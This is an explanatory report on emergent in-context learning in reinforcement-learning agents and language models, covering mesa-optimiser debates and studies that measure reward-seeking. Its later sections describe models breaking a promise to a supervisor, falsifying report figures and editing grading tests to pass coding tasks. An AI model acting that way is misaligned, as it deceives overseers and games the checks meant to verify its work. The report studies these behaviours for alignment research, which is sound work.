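Reflections and reasoning can hold the intermediate results of a computation as well as facts. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) prove that a very simple transformer can carry out a learning algorithm by writing down such results and rereading them. A chain of thought is a series of these results that a model produces before its final answer.

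The algorithm is temporal difference learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. It uses the same prediction error as the standard account of dopamine. The transformer receives a record of n steps. Each step contains a list of numbers x describing the state, the reward R that followed, and the next state's description. The estimated value of a state is x·w, where w is a list of adjustable numbers. These belong to the transformer's context and are separate from its own fixed weights. At each step of the chain, the transformer writes an improved w:

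w_new = w + (α/n) Σ (R + γ x_next·w − x·w) x.

The sum runs over the whole record, α sets the step size, and γ here discounts rewards within the task.

Suppose there is only one state, with x = 1. It always gives a reward of 1, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before, so the true value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With α = 0.5, the estimates are 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.16, …, and each step removes a quarter of the remaining error. Longer reasoning can't correct an unrepresentative record, though. If the reward varied around 1 but happened to average 1.1 in the record, the estimates would approach 2.2.

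The paper contains three main results:

- With one particular setting of the transformer's weights, each step of the chain performs exactly one update of this algorithm.
- The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record. Apart from logarithmic factors, this floor falls in proportion to 1/n.
- As the chain grows longer, the same weights bring a suitable training loss to zero, its lowest possible value.

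The proofs assume a single layer with a simplified form of attention, a carefully arranged prompt, a small enough step size and a long enough record. They also assume that the environment keeps returning to all its states. Most importantly, the transformer only evaluates a fixed way of acting and never chooses an action, so the theory doesn't cover exploration.

The third result shows that, for records from a single environment, these weights are among the best possible. Other weights might be equally good, so this result also doesn't show that training would find these. In a small experiment with 5,000 generated environments and chains of 16 steps, Xie and colleagues left all the weights free to change, and gradient descent produced nearly the predicted pattern.

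The construction resembles Cotter and Conwell's fixed-weight networks, but this transformer keeps the changing values in its context rather than in circulating signals. Writing to its context gives a transformer a form of recurrence, because it can use the result of one computation as the input to the next.

### How much of the learning did people design?

These methods are more deliberately designed than the early recurrent agents, so it is less clear that their learning to learn emerges from training. LaMer prompts the model to reflect by looking for its mistakes and making a better plan, which already outlines a learning procedure. Training then rewards reflections for their effect on the next attempt. On Sokoban, LaMer without reflections did worse than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues contrast MAGE with methods that rely on "emergent behaviors" because MAGE explicitly trains the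 model to learn to learn.

RL² already had a multi-attempt objective. LaMer's objective differs mainly in its discount for later attempts. MAGE's reward for improvement mostly shifts weight to the final attempt, so it is less specialised than it looks. None of these objectives specifies what the agent should try, what it should remember or how it should change its plan.

The reflection prompt gives the model a set point at which to write a summary, but the model itself has to work out what went wrong. Reflexion used a similar prompt without further training and did no better than the untrained model on Sokoban, so the prompt alone is not enough to produce the improvement. The prompt isn't always necessary either, since LaMer without reflections still did far better than ordinary training on MineSweeper and Webshop.

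This evidence suggests that training over several attempts gives the agent a long horizon, while reflections give it a compact memory and some designed guidance. That guidance seems to matter most on Sokoban. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the same combination to agents that search for information, where it also beat training on final outcomes alone. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) goes further in designing exploration. It explicitly trains the agent to explore and adds a separate exploration phase before the agent acts.

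ORBIT provides the strongest case for emergence among these language agents. In one maze, after two failures, the agent recalled in its reasoning which routes it had tried and chose another, although no prompt had asked it to reflect. But its instructions said it would face the same task several times and should use what it had learned. Training the agent without that instruction would show how much it depends on it. Qwen3 could also already reason in writing and had been trained on a great deal of text about people learning from mistakes. Separating the effect of this pretraining would require a model that had never been trained on such text.

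## What the result implies for how capable agents might arise

In 2020, Adam Scholl posted notes on Matt Botvinick's interview to LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety. Botvinick's account of an emergent learning algorithm alarmed some readers, because training that can produce a learning algorithm nobody asked for might also produce an agent with aims nobody chose. One reader also took it as support for the idea that large enough networks will find better internal algorithms without new insights from researchers.

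Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, called the finding basic theory in a comment. He objected less to the notes than to the post becoming the highest-rated ever on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, for a result that anyone familiar with partial observability should have expected. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that the result was not new and added that it gave no evidence about the network's internal structure.

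The debate mixed three claims that need different evidence: that the agent learns while its weights stay fixed, that theory had already predicted this, and that the network has become a mesa-optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. That objective may differ from the training objective.

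### Does the agent learn?

By the end of the debate, hardly anyone disputed that the agent learns. Shah doubted it at first, when he had only skimmed the 2018 paper, but later accepted that the learning happens in the network's activity. Another participant suggested avoiding the word "learning", because it can mean anything from responding to an observation to running a full reinforcement-learning algorithm.

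Hubinger gave a general reason to expect inner learning: the outer algorithm can use the result of an action only after the agent has acted. If the agent must learn something before it can act well, the network has to do that learning itself. The other participant replied that an outer algorithm could update the weights after every step, and that training would probably produce learning to learn even then.

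The reply is plausible, because timing is only part of the reason. In the two-arm task, updating the weights after each pull could in principle switch the agent to the left arm by the second pull. But a weight change large enough to do that after one observation would also affect the agent's behaviour in the next task, where the right arm may be good. Memory avoids this problem because it resets between tasks.

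### Was it predictable?

Shah's argument works well for the best policy. Shah added that any intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning would have to learn without gradient descent, since learning quickly is part of being intelligent.

Scholl replied that the DeepMind researchers had been surprised, although several had a background in computer science. Shah had no good explanation for their surprise and accepted it as evidence that the result was less obvious than it seemed. But the surprise may partly reflect the DeepMind paper's audience of neuroscientists. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, presented RL² mainly as a method they had managed to get working.

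The theory is much less useful for predicting whether training will find the best policy. Researchers could not have used it to predict how often networks would fail at Harlow's task, or that a safe arm could stop RL² agents from exploring. They learned more from the experiments about when training fails than about what a successful agent does.

The theory also doesn't specify how the agent must work internally. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, points out that the classical results show only that belief states and a model of the environment are sufficient for optimal behaviour. A completely different mechanism might work equally well. An older theorem holds that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but on a simple task that "model" may amount to always taking the same action.

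Varied tasks can rule out such trivial solutions. Nayebi describes a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues for agents that see everything relevant and always act the same way in the same situation. If an agent of this kind performs well enough on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how its actions change the environment. The result doesn't cover bandits, where the payoffs are hidden, and an agent that has a model of its environment doesn't necessarily search through it.

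### Is the trained network a mesa-optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues had described the two 2016 papers on recurrent agents as the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimisers. Scholl therefore found it odd that Hubinger did not count the results as new evidence. Hubinger's two positions are compatible, because the networks were good candidates for mesa-optimisers, but experiments that measured only their behaviour could not show whether they searched internally.

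A commenter illustrated the problem with an agent that does Harlow's task by usually picking the image that brought the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise picking at random. This agent would improve within a lifetime without considering any plans. Another reader replied that the networks seemed to do better than this by keeping the statistics a Bayesian would need. The comparison with exact solutions has since supported that for simple tasks, but an agent can update statistics such as a count of heads and tails without searching over plans.

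Exploration can also look like a mesa-optimiser's search. AdA tries different pairs of objects in the environment until one produces the cube it needs, whereas a mesa-optimiser compares options internally before it acts. An agent could explore well without comparing options internally, by following fixed responses such as "if the last pair vanished, try another".

Scholl found it hard to imagine an agent navigating new mazes without something that deserved to be called search. Shah replied that a definition this broad would make every generally intelligent system a mesa-optimiser. The definition would then settle whether such systems are mesa-optimisers, and no experiment could provide evidence either way.

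Under the narrower definition, the two-step task is weak evidence because a habit can produce the same choices. The best candidate among the recurrent agents is the one that navigated the 32-state map. Its value estimate improved before it could move, which suggests internal computation over possible routes. To show search, researchers would need to find those routes in the network's activity, identify the values it assigns to them, and change those values to see whether it chooses a different route.

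A follow-up discussion on the forum considered agents that, like a thermostat, control something without searching. A complex enough controller of this kind might still adapt to new situations and resist disturbances, so knowing whether a network is a mesa-optimiser isn't enough to tell how capable or dangerous it is.

### Could better environments replace better algorithms?

If training can produce a learning algorithm, researchers may make more progress towards capable agents by improving environments and memory than by designing the algorithm themselves. AdA's gains from larger task pools and longer memory support this, as does OmniRL's improvement when it had too many training tasks to memorise.

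However, outer training can require a great deal of experience. The successful networks on Harlow's task typically needed thousands of short lifetimes. If each lifetime were a month in an unfamiliar job, 5,000 of them would take more than 400 years. Simulators can run many lifetimes in parallel, but someone has to build a simulator that contains what the job requires. Outer training also becomes harder as lifetimes get longer, as the RL² results on bandits showed.

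Pretraining on text avoids much of this work because people have already produced the data. It doesn't directly teach a model to explore, so developers also train the model with rewards, which requires the same kind of work on a smaller scale.

Frozen weights impose another limit. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's approximations will therefore become inadequate somewhere, so it has to keep updating them.

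Inner learning can do some of this updating, but it is limited by what fits in memory and by the skills the weights support. For example, a demonstration did not help AdA use a tool. Written notes can extend a language agent's memory beyond one context window, but they don't help much if the agent can't do what they describe.

This is an argument against switching off outer learning, but it doesn't settle whether inner learning is useful. The rental driver can adjust to today's brakes and still form better habits over the following years. Artificial agents could also do both, though the weight changes would have to preserve older skills. Sutton calls the loss of old skills during new training "totally curable", but the examples in this report don't support a claim that strong.

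### Searching for the learning algorithm directly

Researchers can also search for a learning algorithm directly instead of waiting for one to form in an agent's memory. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., Nature, 2025) took this approach. Reinforcement learning moves an agent's action probabilities and predictions towards targets, and a person usually writes the formula that calculates those targets from the agent's experience. In this study, a second network produced the targets from the agent's outputs, actions and rewards.

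The team trained many agents with these targets in a wide range of environments. They then adjusted the second network by gradient descent so that the agents would earn more reward. This network could develop new kinds of prediction for the agents to learn, because the team did not define in advance what some of the agents' outputs meant.

The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed rules on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks not used to discover it. So a learned rule can transfer to new environments and compete with the best hand-designed ones.

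Like a learned optimiser, this rule is a dedicated mechanism for changing weights, so the result is evidence against the idea that progress no longer depends on the update rule. But the better rule came from experience in varied environments, which supports the other half of the inference, that such experience matters.

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune argues for combining these approaches. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then assemble them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, and generate the environments in which both improve. People would still design the outermost process and supply the computing power.

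AdA covers part of this programme, since its tasks came from a generator and its inner learning emerged during training. But people designed the transformer, the outer algorithm, the selection method and the kinds of rules XLand allowed. First-Explore, which Clune later developed with Norman, also relies on a designed objective to produce exploration.

The evidence therefore favours a weaker inference, that varied environments and memory can replace a hand-written procedure for learning *within* a task. Researchers still have to make outer training work, and so far they have done so with well-designed architectures and update rules.

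### The comparison with evolution

Clune presents natural selection as proof that a simple outer process can eventually produce general intelligence. In this analogy, evolution is the outer learning and a person's learning over a lifetime is the inner learning. Several commenters in the 2020 debate used the same comparison to argue about goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet most people care about many other things and few could define genetic fitness correctly.

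In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who researches brains and AI safety, objects to using the evolution analogy to predict how people will build general AI. He expects people to write the main learning algorithm themselves and use automated search to fill in some details. An evolution-like search would have to run a slow learning process many times just to find out which versions work. On this view, human engineers take the place of evolution, and the genome is more like a program's source code than a network's trained weights.

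The amounts of information involved support Byrnes's point that the comparison is loose. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes (three billion base pairs at two bits each). A brain has many trillions of synapses, so most of what a person knows has to come from experience. GPT-3 reverses these proportions, because its weights hold far more information than its context window can. Later models have far longer contexts, but most of their knowledge still comes from outer learning.

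Neither picture fits language models perfectly. People wrote the outer algorithm, as Byrnes expects, but a form of inner learning appeared anyway. This inner learning adds to the skills stored in the weights, whereas in the evolutionary story it produces nearly all of an agent's abilities.

Byrnes also prefers to call the brain a "steered optimiser". Evolution can't correct a person's aims during life, but the brain's reward system keeps sending signals that shape them. It would therefore be useful to look for a mismatch between the signals that steer a learner and the aims it develops under them, which researchers can do directly in AI systems.

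### Can developers control what the agent learns?

Emergent learning also suggests that developers may not control what the agent learns. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues raised the concern that an agent that learns to learn from a single stream of data could acquire undesirable properties. They considered this an open problem for AI safety.

Developers have more control when they choose the tasks, as the bandits with linked arms showed. But they may build a regularity into the tasks without noticing. Training will then favour agents that rely on it, and the agents' mistakes will show up only when the regularity no longer holds.

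The same thing can happen with goals. One well-known agent learned to play a video game in which a coin lay at the right-hand end of every level. It was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when researchers moved the coin. It had learned a skill that worked in new levels, but also an aim that its designers didn't intend.

An RL² agent receives its reward as an input. During training, that input always matches the reward used to adjust the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the agent will follow the input even if someone falsifies it. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's rat simulation, the network's preferences similarly followed an altered prediction-error input.

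### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Language models don't usually receive their training reward as an input, but they may learn to predict what earns it. During reinforcement learning, a grader, such as another model or a set of tests for code, scores the model's answers. The model could learn to do what users want, or it could learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the model behaves the same either way.

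Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about two authorities with opposite preferences. In one set, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. A second set reverses this.
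2. Train one copy of the model to predict the first set of documents and another copy to predict the second. The documents describe what each authority likes but never show a model acting on it.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and compare their behaviour.

If the first copy uses single quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers usually report such gaps in log-odds, which makes it easier to compare common habits with rare ones.

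Describing two authorities that disagree solves a problem from early tests. When the documents described only one authority, models often assumed that other authorities would agree with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies covering three coding habits and every pair of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little, so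 they had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
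| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% figure is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore barely changed its dishonesty, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated it. The early checkpoint became more honest after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length. The gap between the early and late checkpoints widened similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in official reports.

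Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests used to grade them. In short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

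### What the reward-seeking evidence can establish

These experiments provide evidence of a learned goal in a behavioural sense, since the late checkpoint behaved differently when its beliefs about the grader changed. They don't test inner learning, because the new beliefs entered through changes to the weights and the researchers did not measure whether the model improved within a task.

These results can't show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also don't establish that it is a mesa-optimiser, though its written reasoning sometimes comes close to the definition. In one example that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it could not complete the task, predicted that the code tests would then fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. Its reasoning compared two options by the score each would receive.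 But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what causes its actions, and a selected example doesn't show how common such comparisons are.

The method also made some mistakes in a check where the researchers knew the right answer. They trained one model to please users, but on three of four tests the method found it leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that model. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more informative than the gap at any one stage, because biases in the documents should affect every stage similarly.

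The rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and reported that the effect did not appear. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning a model receives. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a negative result on a new model could mean that the documents failed to change its behaviour, since their method took a lot of adjustment.

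### Why a general strategy might spread

A mathematical account of training could help predict when such tendencies will appear. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. A trait can be anything measurable about the model's responses, such as their length or whether they mention a grader. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning setups. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

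A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for evolution. In its simplest form, where each kind of response becomes more common in proportion to its reward,

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses have the trait of considering what the grader wants. These succeed 60% of the time, and the rest 50%. The average reward is 0.51, and the covariance between the trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.009. In one round, the trait's frequency therefore rises by 0.009/0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the success rates stay the same, about 81% of responses have the trait after 20 rounds.

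A trait can become more common during training without causing the higher reward. In a small artificial example, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded only a hidden measure of quality. Traits that tended to accompany quality became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that no response showed could not spread.

Variety matters because a general strategy can gain strength in every environment. Suppose a general strategy starts with a weight of 0.001, and each environment has a local habit with a weight of 1. Both work equally well, and each round of training multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.2 wherever it applies. The 60 rounds are divided equally among the environments.

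| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of the general strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 56,348 | 56 |
| 2 | 30 | 237 | 56 |
| 3 | 20 | 38 | 56 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 56 |

With three or more environments, the general strategy overtakes the habits even though it starts a thousand times weaker. This assumes that practice in one environment strengthens the general strategy everywhere, which may be only partly true of real networks. In a more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out less likely.

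The same reasoning applies to learning to learn. "Find out what this task requires, then do it" is also a general strategy, and its advantage over memorised answers grows as tasks become more varied. The conditions that encourage inner learning may also encourage reward-seeking, since the grader's standards are another hidden feature of the task. But van der Weij's framework describes the spread of any trait, so it can't be used on its own to establish either inner learning or a learned goal.

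More varied training usually helps correct a mistaken goal. If the coin is sometimes on the left, an agent that always runs right loses reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well in every environment that developers add.

Doing what users intend is also a general strategy. If graders always rewarded exactly that, both strategies would earn the same, so reward would favor neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders make mistakes that a model can predict. Suppose both strategies succeed on 90% of tasks, and reward-seeking also exploits a faulty grader on another 5%. Its odds relative to the other strategy then grow by a factor of 0.95/0.90 each round, or about 15 over 50 rounds. Developers can reduce this pressure by making graders more accurate, even if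 they can't choose the model's strategy directly.

A test with frozen weights could connect reward-seeking to inner learning. Researchers would let a model discover over several attempts that its grader rewards something different from what its user wants, then see which it learns to pursue. But a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. Models that read about such a conflict in their prompt sometimes sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that choice, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues put beliefs in the weights instead.
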